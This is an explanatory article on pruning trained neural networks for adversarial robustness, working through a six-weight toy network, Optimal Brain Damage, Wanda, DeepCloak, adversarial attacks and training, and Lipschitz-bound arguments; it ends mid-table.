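# Pruning and post-hoc analysis of trained models for robustness

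## What is removed from a trained model, and what does robustness mean?

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, such as single weights, whole neurons or larger blocks. Engineers mostly prune to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Some researchers instead prune for robustness, which means that a model stays accurate when someone tampers with its input or when the input differs from the training data. They hope that some parts of a trained network do little for its task or react far too strongly to tiny changes in the input, and that removing those parts makes the network more robust.

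### A network with six weights

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Take one that sorts images of just two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, into class A and class B. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.05x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

The output is a score, s = h₁ − 2h₂. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. The weights are the six multipliers (2, −0.05, −1, 1, 1 and −2), and training sets their values. The activations are the neurons' outputs, h₁ and h₂. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a neuron is either on or off for a given input.

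The image (0.6, 0.2), from class A, gets a score of 1.19, and the image (0.2, 0.8), from class B, gets −0.84. Both are classified correctly. Training uses a finer measure than right or wrong, called the loss, which grows as the score moves in the wrong direction. The common logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Its average over these two images is 0.31.

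Setting the weight −0.05 to zero changes the scores to 1.2 and −0.8 and the average loss to 0.32, but neither answer changes. Setting the weight −2 to zero instead puts the second image in the wrong class and gives an average loss of 0.58. So the weight −0.05 was unnecessary on these two images. The model might need it for other images, so a weight can only be called unnecessary relative to a stated set of data.

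In general, the weights form a list θ. A mask m is a list of the same length made of ones (keep) and zeros (remove), and m ⊙ θ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Pruning means choosing the mask that makes the loss L(m ⊙ θ) as low as possible while ‖m‖₀, the number of ones in the mask, is at most k. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, which is one in six in the example. Nobody can try every mask on a network with millions of weights, so pruning methods score the parts and remove those with the lowest scores.

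### Ways to prune

Removing the weight −0.05 is unstructured pruning. Structured pruning would remove the whole second neuron and its three weights. Unstructured pruning usually reduces accuracy less at the same sparsity, because each weight can be chosen individually. But it leaves zeros scattered through the weight tables, and ordinary hardware still stores and multiplies them. Structured pruning leaves a smaller network that runs faster without special hardware.

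Pruning can happen all at once (one-shot) or in rounds (iterative), and may be followed by fine-tuning, which is further training to repair the damage. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) measured how much these choices matter on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Without retraining, they could remove half the connections without losing accuracy. One round of pruning and retraining reduced the network to a fifth of its original size, and repeated rounds reduced it to a ninth. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

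Fine-tuning also makes robustness experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher prunes a model and then fine-tunes it on attacked images, any gain may come from the extra training rather than the pruning. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to compare the pruned model with an unpruned one given the same extra training.

### From compression to lottery tickets

Early work on pruning had aims other than robustness. Around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted about 1,500 of the 2,578 adjustable parameters in a network for recognising handwritten zip code digits, and after retraining saw almost no change in performance. They wanted speed, less need for training data and better generalisation, meaning accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also wanted to save hardware and storage,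 and their method adjusts the surviving weights at each removal so that no retraining is necessary. Han and colleagues wanted to save energy on mobile devices, where fetching a number from external memory took about 700 times as much energy as an addition. They cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million. Generalisation is related to robustness, but it assumes no attacker and no change in the kind of data.

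In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked why we don't train the smaller, pruned network from the start. Until then, researchers had found that a pruned architecture trained from scratch did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and trained the pruned network. On small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the pruned network matched the original's accuracy at 10 to 20% of its size or less. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone for at most as many steps.

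The starting values matter as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin gave the winning tickets of one MNIST network new random values, accuracy dropped below the original network's with 21% of the weights left. With their original starting values, accuracy held until 2.9% were left. On larger networks, the remaining weights often have to be reset to their values from early in training rather than their initial values. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still list efficiency and scalability as open issues. For robustness research, the lottery ticket hypothesis adds a second goal besides repairing a model, which is to find a small subnetwork that is easy to train to be robust.

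### Kinds of robustness

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* (2022) and found that "robustness" has no settled meaning. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's own parameters, so any network that still performs well after pruning is, more or less by definition, robust. In most of the literature, however, the word refers to how well a model handles changes in its input.

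An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the alteration. Under the L∞ norm, the most common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. The L₂ norm instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a named attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy against all attacks within that budget, since a stronger attack may succeed where the named one failed.

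Provable robustness, also called certified robustness, removes that doubt with a proof that no change to a given input within the budget makes the model wrong. The verified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. Some proofs use the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. If L is small, a small change in the input cannot change the output much. The exact constant is intractable to compute for neural networks in general, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, so researchers use upper bounds.

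In distribution shift, the data a model receives in use differ from its training data although no attacker has altered them, for instance because poor light makes photographs noisy. Models often fail under distribution shift because they rely on spurious features, such as green pasture in pictures of cows, which predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Tests on clean data will not reveal it. A robust language model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, even when the user rewords them to get past the refusal. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, but it would have the opposite fault of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones.

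### Attacks, and training against them

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss for the true label y. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Each change is tiny, but together they shift the sum in a neuron with n inputs and weights of average size m by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights around 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sum shifts by almost 8. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

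Carlini and Wagner warn in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for the best result. The six-weight network shows how misleading this can be. At the image (0.6, 0.2), the second neuron is off, and the score's slope is 2 for x₁ and −0.05 for x₂. With a large budget of 0.4, FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂ to reach (0.2, 0.6), where the score is −0.43 and the answer is wrong. Pruning the weight −0.05 makes the slope for x₂ exactly zero, so FGSM leaves x₂ unchanged and stops at (0.2, 0.2), where the score is 0.4 and the answer is right. The pruned network looks robust, but it still gives the earlier altered image, (0.2, 0.6), a score of −0.4. Pruning has stopped FGSM from finding the adversarial example without removing it, an effect that researchers call gradient masking.

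That last check was a transfer attack, which is computed on one model (here the unpruned network) and reused on another. A white-box attack is computed directly on the model being tested, with full access to its weights.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget. It usually starts from a random point near the input. On the pruned toy network, PGD from (0.5, 0.3) with steps of 0.1 switches the second neuron on at the third step and reaches (0.2, 0.6) at the sixth. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. Their results for a single CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, show how far "robust accuracy" depends on the attack:

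| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a second robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

This model owed its resistance to adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every change δ within the budget. PGD approximates the maximum, and ordinary training minimises the average. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM, which takes less computation. This cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left errors of 86 to 90%.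 Adversarial training also needs enough network capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into giving every image the same label, which is a concern for anyone trying to shrink a robust model.

Even PGD can fail, for example when a very confident model makes the gradient vanish. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They ran it on 49 published models with non-random defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten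 percentage points for 13 models, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that passes it can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is adversarially trained and has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-place entry is the same model with MeanSparse, a post-training change that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The changed model's robust accuracy appears to rise to 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but it is 73.10% under an attack adapted to the change, slightly below the original. The pattern repeats on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, the changed model has 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified model.

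### Unnecessary parts, unstable parts

Tocchetti and colleagues sort methods by whether they act on the training data, during training, or on the finished model. They put pruning in the last group, under methods that identify "unnecessary or unstable" neurons and features. One example, DeepCloak, removes features that a classifier does not need and that an attacker could exploit. Another replaces unstable, unimportant ReLU neurons with linear functions rather than deleting them.

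An unnecessary part contributes little to the right answer on the data at hand, so removing it barely affects accuracy and may remove something an attacker could exploit. An unstable part may well be useful, but its output changes a lot when the input changes slightly. In the toy network, the weight −0.05 is unnecessary, while the second neuron performs half of the network's task and is the one the attack exploits. Researchers who prove robustness use "unstable" more narrowly, for a ReLU neuron whose input can be either negative or positive within the budget. The second neuron also meets this definition, because its input is −0.4 at the original image and 0.4 at the altered one.

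In their review of work from 2015 to 2020, Tambon and colleagues also classified pruning as analysis after training, and reported that recent studies had "surprisingly shown" that it improves robustness. But in the first result they describe, the pruned model is almost as robust as the original, which is not an improvement. Suppose a model has 50% robust accuracy and 20% verified accuracy. If pruning raises robust accuracy to 55% under a strong attack, it has added robustness. If robust accuracy stays at 50% with a tenth of the weights, pruning has preserved the robustness gained from adversarial training. If robust accuracy stays at 50% while verified accuracy rises to 40%, the model may have become easier to verify without becoming harder to attack.

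## How do methods tell which parts are unnecessary and which are unstable?

A pruning method scores each weight, neuron or feature. A feature here is the output of one neuron or channel, usually in a late layer. To find unnecessary parts, researchers estimate how much the model would change without each one. To find unstable parts, they measure how much each part's output changes when they alter the input. A part can score high on both measures.

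### Weight size

The score that takes the least computation is the size of the weight, |w|. Magnitude pruning needs no data and sets every weight whose size is below a threshold to zero, either in one layer or across the whole network. Le Cun and colleagues thought it a reasonable starting point because, other things being equal, a small weight matters less than a large one.

A weight's size often doesn't match its importance. A weight multiplies an input, so a small weight on a large input can influence a neuron more than a large weight on a small input. The loss can also be highly sensitive to changes in a small weight. Hassibi and Stork objected that pruning by size often removes the wrong weights, since some small ones are necessary for low error.

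### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss that results from deleting it. They estimated this change from the shape of the loss around the trained weights, because they considered it too laborious to delete each weight individually and measure the loss on the training set each time, even for their small zip code network.

If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, the loss E changes by

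δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. The hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives of the loss, which form a matrix called the Hessian. The entry hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i, meaning how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes.

Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions that leave only one of these terms:

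- Training has converged, so the weights sit at a minimum of the loss. Every slope gᵢ is then zero and the first sum disappears.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the terms that pair one weight with another also disappear. This saved a great deal of computation, because their network's full Hessian had 6.5 million entries.
- The loss is nearly quadratic around the minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

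Deleting a weight changes it by δw = −w, which gives the score

s = ½ · h · w²

A weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.05. By this score, the smaller weight is more important to keep.

On the zip code network, deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it so much that Le Cun and colleagues could not draw its curve on the same scale. The predicted rise in loss matched the real one until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that, the real loss rose faster than predicted because the terms left out of the prediction grew.

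Each assumption can fail. For example, the six-weight network is not at a minimum of its loss. Deleting its weight of −0.05 raises the average loss on the two example images by 0.005, but the formula uses only that weight's curvature, 0.07, and predicts a rise of 0.00009. Nearly all of the actual rise comes from the slope term, which the formula omits.

Adding up the effects of deleting weights separately gives the wrong total when the weights carry the same signal. Suppose a neuron receives a signal of size 1 through two weights of 0.5, and the loss is half the squared change in its output. Deleting one weight raises the loss by 0.125. Deleting both raises it by 0.5, twice the 0.25 obtained by adding the separate increases. Hassibi and Stork therefore used all the second derivatives, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage, like magnitude pruning, often removes the wrong weights.

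Whether a part counts as unnecessary also depends on how one measures performance. Le Cun and colleagues removed a layer from a digit network with 10,000 parameters, halving its size. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network classified slightly more test digits correctly.

### Wanda

Second derivatives are expensive to compute for a language model with billions of weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score called Wanda, for "pruning by weights and activations". It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input that the weight receives:

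Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output neuron i. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values that input j takes when the model runs on a small set of sample texts, called calibration data.

Take two weights that feed the same neuron:

| Weight | Size | Norm of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Magnitude pruning removes A and Wanda removes B. Over the calibration data, deleting A changes the neuron's output by 2.0 (again measured as a norm), four times the change of 0.5 from deleting B.

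Such lopsided inputs are common in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in models with about 6 billion parameters or more, a few features take values around 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing those features seriously harms performance.

Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight w changes the neuron's output by w·x for each piece of text, where x is the input that w multiplies. Squaring those changes and adding them up gives w²‖X‖², which is the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues accordingly describe their method as something like Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time, to preserve that neuron's output rather than the loss of the whole network. Two of Optimal Brain Damage's three assumptions hold exactly for this narrower aim. The error starts at its minimum because the unpruned neuron reproduces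 its own output perfectly, and the squared error of a weighted sum is exactly quadratic in the weights. The third assumption, that the effects of deletions simply add up, can still fail. The narrower aim also means that the score measures how much a deletion changes a neuron's output, but not how much the network's final answer depends on that neuron.

Sun and colleagues used 128 text sequences as calibration data. They ranked the weights within each output neuron and deleted the same share from every neuron, working from the first layer to the last and recomputing the inputs after each layer. In their tests, ranking within each neuron worked better than ranking across a layer for language models, but not for image classifiers.

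The intact LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.0% on seven language tasks. Removing half its weights without fine-tuning lowered the average to 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. For the 65-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda and to 62.7% with magnitude pruning. SparseGPT, which keeps the paired terms of the Hessian and adjusts the surviving weights, did about as well as Wanda but took up to 300 times as long to compute its scores.

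Those models date from 2023, but later papers support the comparison. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) still describes magnitude pruning as effective for smaller networks but poor for large ones, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a report on compressing a Polish language model, presents Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to Wanda's score, which restores some of the information Wanda omits.

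### Unnecessary for which data?

A weight's Wanda score can change greatly with the calibration data. If different texts gave weight A's input a norm of 2 instead of 20, A's score would fall to 0.2 and Wanda would remove A instead of B.

Suppose someone scores the weights of the six-weight network using only the class A image (0.6, 0.2). The second hidden neuron is off for that image, so the weight −2 on its output gets a Wanda score of zero. Yet deleting that weight makes the network misclassify the class B image.

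*ConceptPrune* (2024) uses this dependence to remove a concept from an image generator. It computes Wanda scores on prompts chosen for that concept, then prunes the weights with the *highest* scores. The formula is the same as in ordinary pruning, but the choice of prompts makes it a way to look for the weights that the concept depends on.

The main difficulty for robustness is that calibration data normally contain no attacks. A weight whose input stays near zero on clean data gets a low Wanda score. Deleting that weight helps if an attacker could raise the input to push the model towards a wrong answer, but does harm if the weight helps the model classify noisy images correctly. A score computed on clean data cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

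### DeepCloak

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, started from the idea that a classifier picks up features it does not need, and that an attacker can push an input along those features without changing what a person sees. Their method looks for such features by attacking the network and watching what moves:

1. Take a trained classifier and a set of training images.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each image.
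3. Run both versions through the network and record the features in the last layer before classification.
4. For each feature, add up the absolute difference between its two values over all the images.
5. Set the features with the largest totals to zero with a fixed mask, and leave the rest of the network as it is.

The method needs no retraining, and part of the training set is enough to find the mask.

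Steps 2 to 4 measure only instability, although Gao and colleagues call these features unnecessary. The procedure doesn't check whether the classifier needs a feature or how much weight the final layer gives it. In the six-weight network, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.4 on both example images moves the first hidden neuron by a total of 1.64 and the second by 1.00, so DeepCloak would mask the first. But the second neuron's output weight is −2, so its movement shifts the score by 2.00, more than the first neuron's does. The network also needs both neurons, and without the first it gives the class A image a score of zero.

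DeepCloak's results on real networks varied a great deal. The table covers the four networks that Gao and colleagues tested, three on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. The attack was FGSM at strength 10, and the "best mask" is the one with the highest robust accuracy among those tried.

| Network | Robust accuracy, no mask | Robust accuracy, 1% masked | Robust accuracy, best mask | Clean accuracy, no mask | Clean accuracy, best mask |
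|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164 | 29.6% | 39.2% | 42.3% (2% masked) | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 25.5% | 26.5% | 29.9% (9% masked) | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| VGG | 23.6% | 24.4% | 26.3% (10% masked) | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Small MNIST network | 55.9% | 56.0% | 58.4% (10% masked) | 98.3% | 98.1% |

ResNet-164 has 256 features in the masked layer, so masking 1% removes two or three of them. Removing them raised robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.7%. On the other three networks, masking 1% raised robust accuracy by about one point or less, so the headline result depends on a few features in a single network.

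The attack is an even weaker point. An ordinarily trained network that gets 25 to 30% of images right against FGSM, which takes a single step, usually does far worse against an attack with many steps. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and its accuracy fell to 0.7%. The networks and attack settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that DeepCloak's starting figure of 29.6% already reflects an easy test.

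Gao and colleagues may also have reused their attack images. They write that they made adversarial examples from the test set and "test all adversarial samples on each DNN model". This probably means that they computed one set of attacked images on the unmasked network and showed them to every masked version, but "each DNN model" could also refer to the different architectures, with new images for every mask. If they did reuse the images, the reported figures measure resistance to a transfer attack. DeepCloak removes the features that the attack on the original network changes most, so that attack should work less well afterwards. An attacker who knew about the mask would target the features that remain.

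Testing on reused attack images can make a mask appear to fix a weakness that is still there. Suppose a classifier adds two features, a = 3x₁ − 0.6 and b = 2x₂ − x₁, and chooses class A when the sum is positive. The image (0.2, 0.2) belongs to class A and has a sum of 0.2. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers both pixels to (0.1, 0.1), which makes the sum −0.2 and the answer wrong. Feature a has moved by 0.3 and feature b by 0.1, so DeepCloak masks a, and the answer then depends only on b. On the old attack image, b is 0.1 and the answer is right. But if the attacker computes FGSM again on the masked classifier, it raises x₁ and lowers x₂ to reach (0.3, 0.1), where b is −0.1 and the answer is wrong again.

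The 39.2% for ResNet-164 is therefore an upper bound from a weak test. DeepCloak shows that a few features can account for much of the effect of one attack. To show that masking those features makes the network more robust, Gao and colleagues would have needed to generate new adversarial examples against each masked network with a strong multi-step attack.

### Latent vulnerability

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, extended this kind of measurement to every layer. They define the vulnerability of a feature as the average distance between its value on a clean input, z, and its value on the attacked copy, z̃:

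v = E‖z − z̃‖

Averaging v over the features in each layer, and then over the layers before the output, gives the vulnerability of the whole network. They suspected that this internal distortion is the leading cause of adversarial vulnerability, but reducing it was not enough to make networks robust in their experiments. An ordinary VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 had a vulnerability of 0.077 and a robust accuracy of 13.8% against 40 steps of PGD. Ordinary pruning removed about 76% of the network's units and cut the vulnerability to 0.037, but robust accuracy was 14.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. An adversarially trained network had a higher vulnerability than the pruned one, at 0.050, but its robust accuracy was 49.9%.

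Deleting features lowers the average vulnerability partly because a deleted feature outputs zero for every input. The average therefore falls whether or not the model gives better answers. The measure also depends on scale. Halving all the values in one ReLU layer and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the network's answers unchanged but halves that layer's vulnerability. Madaan and colleagues' own defence learns its mask from the loss on adversarial examples rather than relying on this measure alone. Proofs of robustness instead use the narrower test for unstable ReLU neurons.

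### Useful features that an attacker can flip

DeepCloak was based on the idea that attackers exploit features a classifier doesn't need. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of those features help it predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any such feature, including patterns too faint for people to see.

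Their definitions separate usefulness from robustness. Let y be 1 or −1 for the two classes, and let f(x) be a feature, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

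A feature with an average agreement of 0.3 is useful. If an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.1, it stays positive at 0.2, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class, so Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful but non-robust.

To show that such features exist in real data, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing.

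The alterations might have added faint traces of the new class's robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the new label depended on the old one. For instance, they labeled every dog "cat". In that training set the visible features of a dog predict "cat", so a network that relied on them would get normal images wrong. The new network still got 43.7% of normal images right, so it must have learned a good deal from the patterns that people cannot see.

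Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also tried attack images that fooled one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting weights. Training on those gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. So some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

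Removing a part of the network that contributes only to a blind spot should not reduce accuracy, but removing a part that carries a useful pattern takes that pattern away from the classifier as well as from the attacker. To estimate how common each case is, Crawford and colleagues checked whether successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network also changed the output of four similar networks. With a budget of 3 on the 0–255 scale, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the others, which suggests that they exploited blind spots. With a budget of 8, the usual one in robustness research, only 0.2% did, so almost all the successful attacks worked through patterns that several networks had learned from the data.

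Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy networks lose without those patterns. They rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. An ordinary network trained on these images was noticeably more robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 84.5%. Robust accuracy rose from 3.7% to 42.2% at a budget of 3, but only from 0.7% to 2.0% at a budget of 8. An adversarially trained network had 87.8% clean accuracy and 61.6% robust accuracy at the larger budget. The evidence is indirect because the experiment removes features from the data rather than from a trained network, and the artificial images may account for some of the lost accuracy.

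Useful but non-robust features may also be hard to remove one at a time. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into those that come from unrelated quirks of a dataset and those that are entangled with robust features. A pruning method could in principle delete the unrelated ones cleanly, but deleting an entangled one may also damage the robust feature. Crawford and colleagues found signs of the same entanglement in their rebuilt images. The network trained on them went back to using non-robust features, although the images came from a robust model.

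Whether a model needs a part and whether an attacker can easily disturb it are therefore separate questions, with four possible combinations:

| | Stable under attack | Unstable under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | A feature that responds to the overall shape of an animal. Removing it costs accuracy and brings no gain in robustness. | A faint pattern that predicts the label but that an attacker can reverse, like those in the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. Removing it closes a way in for the attacker but costs accuracy. |
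| **Not needed** | A neuron that outputs zero for every input, clean or attacked. Removing it makes the network smaller and changes nothing else. | A feature that responds to noise in the background and that still has some influence on the answer. Removing it can make the model harder to fool at little cost. |

Pruning adds robustness with the least loss of clean accuracy when it removes parts that are both unnecessary and unstable (the bottom right cell). A necessity score computed on clean data picks out all the unnecessary parts (the bottom row), while DeepCloak's score picks out the unstable ones (the right-hand column). In ResNet-164, selecting features by instability alone soon removes some that the network needs. Masking the first 1% of features lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Masking a second 1% lowered it by another 2.4 points and added 3.1 points of robust accuracy, and masking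 up to 6% brought no further gain. VGG lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy with 10% of its features masked. To find parts that are both unnecessary and unstable, a method has to measure how much clean accuracy falls without each part and how much accuracy rises under an attack computed afresh on the pruned network.

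## Why should fewer weights make a network less sensitive, and when do they not?

Every weight passes on part of any change in its input, so a network with fewer weights seems to have fewer ways to amplify an attack. Researchers have proved a version of this idea for an upper bound on a network's sensitivity, but the sensitivity itself can rise while the bound falls.

### The norm-product argument

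A layer with weight matrix W turns a change δ in its input into a change Wδ. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a change. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so an input change of size ε grows to at most ‖W₁‖₂ε after the first layer and ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂ε after the second. Continuing to the last layer gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂

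*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be far too high.

The spectral norm doesn't suit an argument about pruning, because removing a weight can raise it. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41. Replacing the −1 with zero raises the norm to 1.62. Two other norms depend only on the sizes of the entries, and neither is ever smaller than the spectral norm:

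- The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The other is √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column and ‖W‖∞ is the largest in any row.

Setting an entry to zero lowers these norms or leaves them unchanged. In the example, the Frobenius norm falls from 2 to 1.73, even though the matrix can now stretch an input change further.

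### A theorem about reinforcement learning

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge et al., 2025) applies the argument to reinforcement learning, where a model learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn reward, by trial and error. At every step, an attacker may alter what the policy observes by up to ε, but not the environment's real state. V(s) is the policy's expected total reward from state s without an attack, with later rewards counting for less. Ṽ(s) is the same total under the worst possible attack. The difference between them is the robustness gap.

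Their Theorem 3.1 uses this stand-in for the Lipschitz constant:

L̃ = the product, over all layers, of min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞)}

(The full formula also multiplies by the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions, which equal 1 for ReLU.) The theorem states that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

In the proof, an attack moves the policy network's output by at most L̃ε. The constant c converts that movement into a shift in action probabilities, and α converts the shift into lost reward. Pruning cannot raise L̃ and does not change the other factors, so it cannot raise the bound on lost reward.

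The guarantee is very weak in practice. With the settings that Pedley and colleagues used for one of their simulated robots, α · c · ε is about 5,900 times the largest reward available in one step. But no attack can reduce the policy's total discounted reward by more than 200 times that one-step reward. The bound is therefore informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034, and a policy with such a small L̃ would hardly react to its observations.

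Pedley and colleagues also bounded the pruned policy's regret under attack. Regret is the reward that a policy misses compared with some reference policy:

regret under attack ≤ clean regret before pruning + α · c · P · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L̃′ · ε

The middle term is the loss from pruning. ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the removed weights, and P measures how strongly the network's output responds as the weights move from their old to their new values. The last term bounds the robustness gap of the pruned policy, whose stand-in constant is L̃′. Pruning lowers the last term but adds the middle one, so even this bound on performance under attack can get worse.

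Engineers can estimate such a loss before deploying a pruned controller. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) gives an upper bound on how far pruning can move a controller's output, which can be calculated without running the physical system. The bound compares the original and pruned controllers on the same observation, so it does not limit how the pruned controller responds to an attack.

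### How pruning can make a network more sensitive

Pedley and colleagues prove only that pruning never worsens the bound, although they write that it "never makes the policy less robust". A network with one input x and two hidden units that both output ReLU(x) shows the difference. The network outputs 3 times the first unit minus 2 times the second. For positive x the two largely cancel, leaving a slope of 1.

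| Network | True slope for positive x | Norm-product bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with output weights 3 and −2 | 1 | √2 · √13 ≈ 5.10 |
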